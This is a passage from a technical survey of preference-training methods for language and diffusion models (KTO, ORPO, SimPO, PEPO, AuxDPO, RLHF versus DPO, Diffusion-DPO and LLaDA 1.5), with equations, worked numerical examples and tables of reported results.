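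$$\lambda_{+}\big[1 - \sigma(\hat r(y) - \beta K)\big] \text{ if good}, \qquad \lambda_{-}\big[1 - \sigma(\beta K - \hat r(y))\big] \text{ if bad}$$

$K$ is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, and training treats $K$ as a constant. KTO uses it as the reference point, moving good responses above it and bad ones below. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ let the developer compensate when one kind of rating is much more common.

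KTO keeps DPO's implicit reward and reference model but drops the Bradley-Terry model and the pairs. Good and bad ratings have separate gradients, so their balance can be adjusted. KTO also gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the implicit reward. A DPO pair with a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.98, close to the maximum. A KTO response equally far on the wrong side of its reference point has a weight of 0.018, compared with 0.25 at the reference point. A mislabelled response therefore does less damage, but the policy may also fail to learn from difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

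Dropping the pairs also has drawbacks. The unknown constant for each prompt cancels within a pair, whereas KTO compares responses to all prompts with a common reference point. If users like every response to an easy prompt, KTO pushes all of their probabilities up, although the probabilities can't add up to more than one. Ratings also can't show which of two good responses is better. Developers should log the implicit rewards of good and bad responses separately, because the two can drift in the same direction. Razin and colleagues left open whether KTO causes likelihood displacement.

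### Training without a reference model

Storing the reference model's log-likelihoods in advance saves memory when the dataset is fixed, but every new response needs a new calculation. Raheja and Pochhi add that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for responses that are very unlikely under the reference model.

SimPO removes the reference model, and so does odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), by Hong and colleagues. ORPO also combines SFT and preference training in one stage:

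$$-\frac{1}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1 - p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1 - p_l}\right)$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the typical probabilities per token, calculated by exponentiating each response's average log-probability. If they are 0.6 and 0.5, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the second term is −λ log 0.6, or 0.51λ. Like DPO, ORPO uses preference pairs and the logistic function, but it applies the function to odds instead of rewards. It drops the KL penalty and relies on imitating the preferred responses to keep the model's text coherent, so those responses must be good enough to imitate.

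Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, asked what SimPO optimises in place of the shared objective. They start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the policy for variety, measured by its entropy $H$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) \quad \Rightarrow \quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\exp(r(y)/\alpha)}{Z}$$

If we follow DPO's derivation, the reward becomes α log π(y) plus a constant that cancels when two responses are compared. The resulting loss is SimPO's without the length normalisation or the target margin, which SimPO adds for practical reasons.

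The new solution is the old one with the reference model's probabilities removed, as if every string had been equally likely at the start. In the toy case with α at 1, responses A, B and C would have probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. But if there were also 1,000 nonsense responses with a reward of −2 each, together they would receive 92% of the probability. The reference model normally prevents this by giving nonsense a low probability.

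Çağatan and Akgün then tried the objective online, on summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All three over-optimised at a learning rate where training with a KL penalty was stable. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model improved on its SFT version, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised at every setting they tried and never beat its SFT version.

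A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference model, and so pulls the policy back. An entropy bonus, however, grows when the policy's responses become less probable, so it can reward the drift. Reversing the bonus's sign stabilised the smallest model but not the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Each setting had only one run, so the differences between model sizes may be partly chance.

SimPO still works well offline. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the target margin partly substitute for the reference model. In DPO, the reference model contributes the log ratio of its probabilities for the two responses, and in a run with the smallest Pythia model these ratios stayed within a narrow range. When they do, replacing them with a constant loses little. This makes SimPO a reasonable choice for short offline runs with a low learning rate, but it doesn't justify dropping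 the KL penalty in online training.

### Over-optimisation on a fixed dataset

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit, because its implicit reward is also estimated from limited data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) compared DPO policies with their starting models after each epoch. The win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell substantially for every base model they tested. Stopping at the lowest validation loss selected a checkpoint with a lower win rate than the best one. Validation loss measures how well the policy orders stored responses, and is a weak guide to the quality of the new ones it generates.

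Their method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO), splits the data into $L$ parts and trains a separate policy on each. It then gives a response high probability only if all the policies do:

$$-\log \sigma(m_\ell + \lambda_\ell), \qquad \pi_{\text{out}}(y) \propto \min_{\ell}\; \pi_\ell(y)\, e^{-\zeta_\ell}$$

The positive shift λ reduces the margin each policy needs, and ζ corrects for differences in the policies' overall scales. Suppose two policies assign the probabilities below to A, B, C and a nonsense response D.

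| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Second policy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| PEPO (ignoring ζ) | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

PEPO keeps the Bradley-Terry model, the reference model and the KL-penalised objective. It changes the assumption that a single fitted implicit reward is trustworthy everywhere, and with it DPO's need for broad coverage. With $N$ pairs, its shortfall against any chosen policy π* is at most on the order of

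$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\, e^{R_{\max}}\, |\mathcal{X}|\, |\mathcal{A}|^2}{N}}, \qquad C^* = \sum_{y} \frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)} \text{, averaged over prompts}$$

up to logarithmic factors and powers of $R_{\max}$, the largest possible reward. |𝒳| and |𝒜| are the numbers of prompts and responses. In the toy case, if the data come from the starting model and π* is the best policy with beta at 1, $C^*$ is 1.75. DPO's guarantee uses the worst value over all policies, which is 5. If nonsense makes up 1% of the data, DPO's constant rises to 100, while $C^*$ stays below 1.8 because the best policy avoids nonsense.

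The proof covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, with no generalisation from one to another. Real text allows so many possible responses that the bound has no practical value, although its dependence on $C^*$ is still informative. Earlier methods with similar guarantees cover broader classes of policy but require knowledge of the distribution that produced the data, which developers rarely have when the responses come from other companies' models.

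In the experiments, PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off with two or three policies. Against the starting Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons, compared with 70.7% for the earlier method χ²PO and 69.7% for DPO with an imitation term. For Mistral, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. These figures come from each method's best epoch, so they don't show how well a developer could choose when to stop. The experiments also used a faster token-by-token approximation of the rule in the proof. PEPO has to run several policies to generate each response. It also doesn't produce a single model for further training, so it suits only the last stage of training. For most projects, testing new responses after every epoch and keeping the best checkpoint is simpler.

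### What to log

These faults leave different traces, and a developer needs several measurements to tell them apart.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of preferred responses | Average per token on a fixed set of held-out pairs | Falls below the reference model's value |
| Log-likelihood of rejected responses | Same pairs, plotted separately | Keeps dropping steeply when already very low |
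| Margin | Training and held-out pairs | Grows without levelling off, or grows only on training pairs |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Log ratios on responses newly sampled from the policy | Speeds up, or rises with no gain in quality |
| Response length | New responses to a fixed set of prompts | Grows faster than length-corrected quality |
| Quality of new responses | People or a judge that had no part in labelling the training data | Falls while the loss improves |

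The KL estimate must use new samples because the stored pairs don't show which other responses have become probable. Methods without a reference model need this measurement too, so a copy of the starting model is worth keeping for evaluation. It also helps to track the log-likelihood of a few responses outside the dataset, such as the starting model's most probable answers and, in safety training, some harmful ones. In the refusal experiment, a rise in the log-likelihood of harmful responses would have revealed the problem directly.

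The choice of which checkpoint to keep should depend on the quality of new responses. A fall in the preferred responses' log-likelihood may be harmless, and a good run can move the model far from the reference model. If quality falls, the other measurements help find the cause. If quality is still rising, they are a reason to read more samples before changing the loss.

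## Choosing between reinforcement learning and direct methods

RLHF and DPO often produce models of different quality, even though they have the same objective and in theory should differ only in the resources training takes. Researchers disagree about why the quality differs.

### When the two methods are equivalent

RLHF's reward model and DPO minimise the same loss and differ only in their formula for the reward. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same solutions under three conditions:

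1. The reward model and DPO's formula can express the same set of reward functions.
2. Both methods find the exact optimum at every stage.
3. The policy network can represent the best policy for the learned reward.

If RLHF and DPO can express the same rewards, they find the same best fit to the preference labels. RLHF then uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that maximises the objective under that reward, which is the policy DPO has already found. It seems plausible that they can express the same rewards, because developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy.

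The proof shows only that RLHF and DPO have the same set of solutions, which holds even when the data has poor coverage. When judges have compared only A and B in the toy case, that set contains many policies, and a DPO run and an RLHF run can end up at different ones. The proof is therefore consistent with the theorems of Song and colleagues.

### When the policy cannot represent the best answer

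A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so it cannot set every response's probability independently. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, use an extreme example to show how this can harm DPO. Their three responses have the same rewards as in the toy case (0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C), but each starts with a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, which starts at zero:

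$$\pi(A) = \frac{1}{Z}, \qquad \pi(B) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi(C) = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = 1 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}$$

Raising θ makes B more probable and C less probable. The best policy would make both more probable than A, but no value of θ can do that.

DPO's implicit reward is βθ higher for B than for A, and βθ lower for C than for A. A positive θ therefore orders B and A correctly but puts C last, while a negative θ puts C first but B below A. DPO favours whichever pairs are most common. If β is 2 and nearly all the comparisons are between B and A, DPO moves θ to 0.5, which matches the true reward gap of 1 between them. The table compares this with other ways of training the same policy.

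| Training | θ | A | B | C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between B and A | 0.50 | 0.307 | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.88 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.21 | 0.328 | 0.265 | 0.406 | 1.08 |
| Reinforcement learning with the true rewards | −0.33 | 0.321 | 0.230 | 0.448 | 1.13 |

With the unbalanced data, DPO makes the second-best response the most likely and leaves the policy worse than before training. The example assumes unlimited labels from judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so noise and scarce data do not cause the failure. The starting policy gives every response a probability of one third, so poor coverage does not cause it either. The failure disappears when the data contains equal numbers of each comparison. If the two kinds of comparison involving C are equally common, DPO moves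 θ the wrong way only when comparisons of B against A make up more than about 65% of the data.

Gopalan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, $P_{ij}$ the true probability that judges prefer $i$, and $\hat P_{ij}$ the probability that the implicit reward predicts. With unlimited data, DPO finds the implicit reward that minimises

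$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{ij} \,\|\, \hat P_{ij}\big)$$

If the policy can fit every $P_{ij}$ at once, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO must trade errors on one pair against errors on another, and the counts determine the outcome. A reward model that can score A, B and C separately avoids this trade-off, but one as limited as the policy would make the same mistake as DPO.

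### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives every response in the dataset an extra adjustable number, δ, and adds these numbers to the margin:

$$-\log \sigma(m + \delta_w - \delta_l)$$

The extra numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. Left unrestricted, they could account for all of it, and the policy would have no reason to change. AuxDPO therefore penalises them unless the following average, taken over the reference model's responses, is close to zero:

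$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = 0$$

If the δ values were rewards, they would push the policy in the direction of this average. In the example, the condition forces B and C to have the same δ, so the gap between them must come from θ, while δ accounts for the advantage both have over A. AuxDPO moves θ to −0.25 however unbalanced the data are, provided every pair appears. This is close to the −0.33 that reinforcement learning reaches, and the difference shrinks as beta grows.

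Training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPOP and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the model was trained on 80% of the benchmark's own questions and tested on the rest, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO also did much better than DPO when training changed only the last layer or a few add-on weights, as a theory about limited policies would predict.

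These tests did not include RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO closes the gap with it. The extra numbers might also help by compensating for mislabelled pairs, which is unrelated to the policy's limits. The theory is accurate only when beta is large enough to keep the policy close to its starting point, but developers often set beta to 0.1 or less.

### Which method wins under which limitation

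Reward models have limits too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO when the reward model, the policy, or both are misspecified. The table gives the results for unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy |
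| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

When only the policy is limited in what it can represent, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy it can represent. Online DPO may not perform as well, even with a sampling method designed to imitate RLHF. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises against a wrong reward, while DPO avoids this error because it doesn't train a separate reward model. If both are limited in the same way, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO, because its samples show how well the implicit reward fits the policy's current responses.

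Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, but worse when only the reward model was limited. It also did worse when both were limited, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

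The table is hard to apply directly because no developer knows the true reward. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, because a reward model only has to score complete responses, while the policy has to learn the value of each token given what could follow it. Suppose a response has two tokens and beta is 1. After the token P, the reference model is equally likely to continue with a token that brings the total reward to 0 or one that brings it to 2. After Q, every continuation gives a total reward of 1. The average reward under the reference model is 1 in both cases, but the best policy can favour the better continuation after P, so P has a value of log((1 + e²)/2) = 1.43, compared with 1 for Q.

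This difference matters more when data are scarce. In Shi and colleagues' analysis of a simple two-token task, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the text, and the dataset has $n$ pairs. The average squared error in the learned reward gaps is

$$\text{RLHF: at most about } \sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: at least about } \frac{d}{n}$$

With $k$ = 10 and both $d$ and $n$ at 10,000, the two limits are about 0.1 and 1 if we ignore constants. A reward model can use the fact that few features matter, but in the policy, the values of future tokens spread that simple pattern across many features. The limits cross at about a million pairs, beyond which the theorem no longer gives RLHF an advantage. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward by a wider margin as the number of pairs fell.

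Shi and colleagues also apply their theory to earlier experiments, with mixed success. For example, they attribute DPO's better results in the original film-review test to PPO's weak reward model, although DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true reward.

### How a reward model can help without adding information

Swamy and colleagues asked why RLHF still tends to outperform direct methods when the reward model and the policy start from the same network and learn from the same pairs. The reward model learns about the judges only from those pairs, and using it to score new responses adds no human judgements. Fitting a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any, which follows from the data-processing inequality in information theory.

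The team trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both the offline and online versions so that the choice of algorithm could not explain any difference in results. The offline version trained on human comparisons. For the online version, the team trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same when the team used only a fraction of the human comparisons. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

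The researchers considered five explanations and found each one incomplete:

- Fresh samples might be useful in themselves, but the reward model's labels for them contain no new information about human preferences.
- Offline DPO might fail to keep the policy close to the reference model, but adding a KL penalty on fresh samples had not fully closed the gap in earlier work.
- Extra samples might make optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely raised the win rate.
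- Reward models might make better use of varied data, but online training still improved the offline policy when all the training responses came from one SFT model.
- Reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar responses. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, and the reason for that was still unclear.

One explanation for why reinforcement learning can outperform DPO is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model only has to tell good summaries from bad ones, whereas a policy has to choose every token so that the result is a good summary. If networks need less data to learn simpler rules, the reward model will be more accurate than DPO's implicit reward. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

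To test this, the team looked for tasks where judging is no easier than writing. One was writing two-word summaries, which requires almost no planning. Online training improved the offline policy's win rate by about one point at most. The other was maximising ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A judge would have to know the human-written summary, and a policy that knew it could copy it. Online training didn't help here either, although there was room to improve, since another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

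The explanation predicts these results, but two-word summaries also leave less room for one policy to beat another. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but widely believed to be hard to find. The policy trained with DPO generated no correct routes, even though its implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

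DPO can learn to recognise good responses without learning to generate them, because its implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model. With beta at 0.1, a response gains an implicit reward of 1 when it becomes about 22,000 times as probable. If the reference model gave it a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the policy would still almost never produce it. So even if generating good responses is harder than recognising them, that does not by itself make the implicit reward less accurate.

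Razin and colleagues instead blame DPO's reliance on exact wording. If the preferred response begins with "Certainly" and the rejected one with "Never", making "Certainly" more probable can take probability away from "Absolutely", which means the same thing. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text, where texts with similar meanings tend to be close together, so raising the score for "Certainly" usually raises the score for "Absolutely" too.

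In one experiment, ordinary and implicit reward models were trained to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds were perfectly accurate on those responses. On paraphrases of them, the ordinary reward models were still perfectly accurate, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. The same study also trained six models of up to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. There, the ordinary reward models were usually better on new chat responses and on paraphrased or translated ones, while the implicit ones did as well or better on mathematics and code.

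Reliance on wording may also explain the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L measures exact words, but it explains the two-word summaries less well. Whichever explanation is right, the experiments on full-length summaries show that a reward model can improve a DPO policy even without new human labels.

### What comparisons of PPO and DPO have found

Two comparisons from 2024 favoured PPO. Shi and colleagues report that, in experiments by Xu, Fu and colleagues, PPO consistently beat DPO once it used normalised advantages, large batches and a gradually updated reference model. Ivison, Wang and colleagues found that PPO could beat DPO on Tülu 2 models with a good reward model. Lambert concludes from these and similar studies that DPO is "a hair behind", but considers the starting model and the data far more important than the algorithm.

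PPO and offline DPO differ in both the algorithm and the source of the responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tests the effects of these two differences separately, on tasks with and without checkable answers. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both clearly beat offline DPO. Semi-online DPO, which less frequently updates the model that generates the responses, performed nearly as well as both. Together with the Reddit experiments, this suggests that training on newly scored responses from the policy matters more than the choice between DPO and a policy-gradient algorithm.

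Even length-corrected win rates are hard to compare across studies. Yang and colleagues compared several direct methods, but not PPO, on AlpacaEval 2, starting each from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Method | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| ORPO | 17.0% | 17.3% |
| KTO | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| IPO | 21.5% | 20.4% |
| DPO | 24.6% | 25.1% |
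| SimPO | 23.5% | 25.9% |
| Yang and colleagues' constrained method | 25.2% | 26.6% |

After correction, the best three methods score within 1.5 points of one another. Kim, Yun and colleagues' offline DPO run, on another Llama 3 model of the same size, reached 41.3%, about 16 points above the DPO score here. We can therefore learn little about the algorithms by comparing a PPO score from one paper with a DPO score from another.

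### What current training recipes use

Published recipes often use more than one method. Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 Think (2025) went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The largest Apertus 1.5 model (2026) went through offline DPO, then online DPO.

Running DPO first makes sense because it takes little compute and can make good responses more common before the compute-intensive sampling begins. The later stage can then correct mistakes that do not appear in the stored pairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* also reports that training only on tasks with checkable answers, or only on tasks without them, did little for performance on the other kind and sometimes lowered it. Training on one kind and then the other brought significant gains, and training on a mixture improved performance on both.

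Lambert advises most practitioners to start with direct methods and synthetic preference pairs, because they are simple and allow quick experiments with the data. He expects reinforcement learning to become more common again in preference training as developers improve the systems they have built for reasoning models.

### Choosing a method

The table suggests which method to try first. A developer should still compare the methods' results on new responses, because a well-tuned run of one method can easily beat a badly tuned run of another.

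| Consideration | Situation | First choice | Reason to choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Too little to generate responses during training | Offline DPO | The stored responses are very unlike the policy's own |
| Compute | Enough to generate and score regular batches | Offline DPO, then semi-online or online DPO | A working PPO or GRPO system is already available |
| Label source | A few thousand human comparisons | A reward model that labels new samples | The reward model does poorly on held-out comparisons |
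| Label source | A reliable AI judge | Online DPO, with the judge labelling each batch | Judging every batch costs too much, so a reward model has to replace the judge |
| Label source | Separate good or bad ratings | KTO | There are enough ratings to train a reward model |
| Checkable rewards | A program can check the answers | Reinforcement learning, often after DPO | The policy almost never succeeds and needs better demonstrations first |
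| Checkable rewards | A program can check only some tasks | Reinforcement learning on both kinds of task | The learned reward is too easy to exploit |
| Model type | A left-to-right model with few trainable parameters | RLHF with a strong reward model | Compute is short, in which case balanced pairs or AuxDPO may help |
| Model type | A left-to-right model far more capable than the reward model | DPO | A better reward model or a reliable judge becomes available |
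| Model type | A model whose exact log-likelihood cannot be computed | A version of either method adapted to that model | Choosing the best of several samples is good enough |

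## When a sequence's likelihood cannot be computed: diffusion models

DPO, PPO and the KL penalty all need the log-likelihood of a complete response, which a diffusion model usually can't compute exactly. Diffusion models dominate image generation and now also produce text. To train them on preferences, developers must either estimate the log-likelihood or use a method that doesn't need it.

### Generating by repeated denoising

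A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually destroys data, as Lai, Song and colleagues explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025). For images, the process adds random noise. The training program takes an image $x_0$, picks a step $t$ between 1 and $T$, and mixes the image with noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

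The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, when hardly anything of the image remains. The network predicts the noise from the noisy image and the step number, and training reduces the squared error of this prediction. If a pixel has the value 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the noisy pixel is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 0.4 = 0.054. The network must predict the −0.4 from this value and the pixels around it. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it, with broad shapes appearing before details.

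Masked diffusion models do the same with text, but they hide tokens instead of adding noise. In training, the program picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability $t$. The network predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate a response, the model starts from a row of masks, predicts every position at once, keeps the most probable predictions and repeats. Filling several positions per step can make generation very fast. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of 892 tokens per second on a coding test for a model with 100 billion parameters.

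### A sum over every path

Suppose someone asks a masked diffusion model which city has the Statue of Liberty, and the response has two tokens, "New" and "York". With both positions masked, the model gives "New" a probability of 0.6 in the first position and "York" 0.5 in the second. Once "New" is visible, "York" has a probability of 0.95. If "York" is visible instead, "New" has a probability of 0.9. If the model fills one position at a time in a random order, it can reach the answer by two paths:

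$$\pi(\text{New York}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 \times 0.95) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 \times 0.9) = 0.51$$

A left-to-right model has only the path that begins with "New". A response of 100 tokens has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, and more if the model can fill several positions in one step. The network has to run separately on each partly filled text, so there is no shortcut for computing the sum. For images, the intermediate versions vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral. DPO needs four of these likelihoods for every preference pair.

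### Diffusion-DPO: denoising errors in place of log-likelihoods

Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to image models as Diffusion-DPO. *Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the derivation before proposing a change to it.

It begins by giving a reward to the whole path from noise to image, and by penalising the KL divergence between the two models' paths. This divergence is at least as large as the one between their finished images. The probability of a path is a product over its steps, so its log ratio is a sum that a program can compute:

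$$\log \frac{\pi(x_{0:T})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}$$

Both models start from the same kind of noise, so the starting point cancels. DPO's usual algebra then gives a loss that contains an average over the paths that could have produced each image:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\!\left[ \log \frac{\pi(x^w_{0:T})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T})} - \log \frac{\pi(x^l_{0:T})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T})} \right] \right)$$

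The dataset holds only finished images, and nobody can efficiently sample the paths by which the policy would have reached them. Diffusion-DPO instead uses paths made by adding noise to those images.

Each path still has $T$ steps. The function −log σ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the loss at an average is at most the average of the losses. Moving the average outside the function gives an upper bound on the loss. The program can estimate this bound from one random step per image.

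Finally, each denoising step follows a bell curve, whose log-probability depends on a squared error. Let $e$ be the squared error in the predicted noise, for the policy or the reference model and for the preferred image ($w$) or the rejected one ($l$). The loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\Big( -\beta T \omega_t \big[ (e^w_{\pi} - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_{\pi} - e^l_{\text{ref}}) \big] \Big)$$

The factor $T$ makes up for using one step instead of all of them, and $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.20 on both images, and the policy's is 0.18 on the preferred image and 0.23 on the rejected one. The bracket is −0.02 − 0.03 = −0.05. If $\beta T \omega_t$ is 20, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313. The margin would be the same if the policy's errors were 0.21 and 0.26, so Diffusion-DPO can make the policy worse at denoising both images.

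Li and colleagues object to the substituted paths because adding noise to an image doesn't retrace how the model would have made it. They instead run a deterministic sampler backwards from the finished image to get a single path. Training converged more than twice as fast with this method. These paths are also approximate, because running the sampler backwards assumes that the predicted noise barely changes between steps.

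Diffusion-DPO can also overfit. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, trained a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters and labelled four of the clusters as preferred. Diffusion-DPO distorted the distribution, and with long training the model stopped producing some kinds of point. They propose training only briefly and amplifying the effect of that training during generation. At each step, the sampler takes the original model's prediction and adds $w$ times the difference between the trained model's prediction and the original's. If the original predicts 0.50, the trained model predicts 0.52 and $w$ is 3, the sampler uses 0.56. This method produced images with higher reward scores and more variety than Diffusion-DPO's, but generation has to run both models.

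### A lower bound for text

For masked diffusion models, the usual substitute for the log-likelihood is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, with $y_t$ standing for the response after masking at rate $t$, it is

$$B_\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\, y_t}\!\left[ \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \text{ masked}} \log p(y_i \mid y_t, x) \right] \le \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

In the two-token example, the bound is the average of the two paths' log-probabilities, ½ log 0.57 + ½ log 0.45 = −0.680. The true log-likelihood is log 0.51 = −0.673. The bound is lower because the average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. The gap grows as the paths' probabilities for the response move further apart.

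Averaging over random masks gives an estimate of the bound, which nobody computes exactly for a long response. Suppose a mask with $t$ = 0.3 hides 30 of 100 tokens, and their log-probabilities add up to −12. Dividing by $t$ gives −40. A second mask, with $t$ = 0.8, hides 80 tokens whose log-probabilities add up to −36, and dividing by $t$ gives −45. The estimate from the two masks is their average, −42.5.

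Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, put these estimates into the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\Big( \beta\big[B_{\pi}(y_w) - B_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[B_{\pi}(y_l) - B_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(y_l)\big] \Big)$$

A lower bound can mislead because its gap differs between responses.

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True log-likelihood | −40 | −41 |
| Gap | 3 | 0.5 |
| Lower bound | −43 | −41.5 |

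The policy is *e* times as likely to produce the preferred response, but judged by the bounds, it appears to favour the rejected one. DPO is partly protected because it compares the policy with the reference model. If the reference model's gaps are also 3 and 0.5, they cancel and the margin is right. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the error is zero at first and appears only as training changes the gaps. Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as negligible for a well-trained model. Later work on reinforcement learning found that the gap can grow large.

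### LLaDA 1.5 and the noise in the estimates

Even with no gap, random masks make the estimates noisy. Zhu and colleagues show that the noise also biases the loss, because −log σ is curved. If the true margin is 0, the loss should be 0.693. If the estimate is +2 half the time and −2 the other half, the loss is 0.127 or 2.127, averaging 1.127.

Noise in the estimated margin also distorts each pair's weight in the gradient. A pair with a true margin of 2 should have a weight of 0.119. If two estimates of that margin are 0 and 4, the weights are 0.5 and 0.018, which average 0.259, so the pair keeps influencing the policy for longer than it should. Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias in the loss is at most the average standard deviation of the estimated margin. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), therefore tries to reduce this noise in three ways.

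**More samples.** The variance of each estimated bound falls in proportion to the number of masked versions of the response.

**One mask per timestep.** If a program draws four samples, its estimate has lower variance with four values of $t$ and one mask each than with one value of $t$ and four masks. Suppose the choice of $t$ contributes a variance of 6 and the choice of mask contributes 2. The variance of the estimate is then 6/4 + 2/4 = 2 with four values of $t$, and 6 + 2/4 = 6.5 with one.

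**Shared randomness.** The policy and the reference model score the same masked versions of each response. If one mask hides difficult words, the policy's estimate might be −45 and the reference model's −46, while an easier mask might give −38 and −39. The difference is 1 with either mask, but if each model had its own random mask, it could be as low as −6 or as high as 8. Zhu and colleagues call this technique antithetic sampling, although statisticians usually call it common random numbers.

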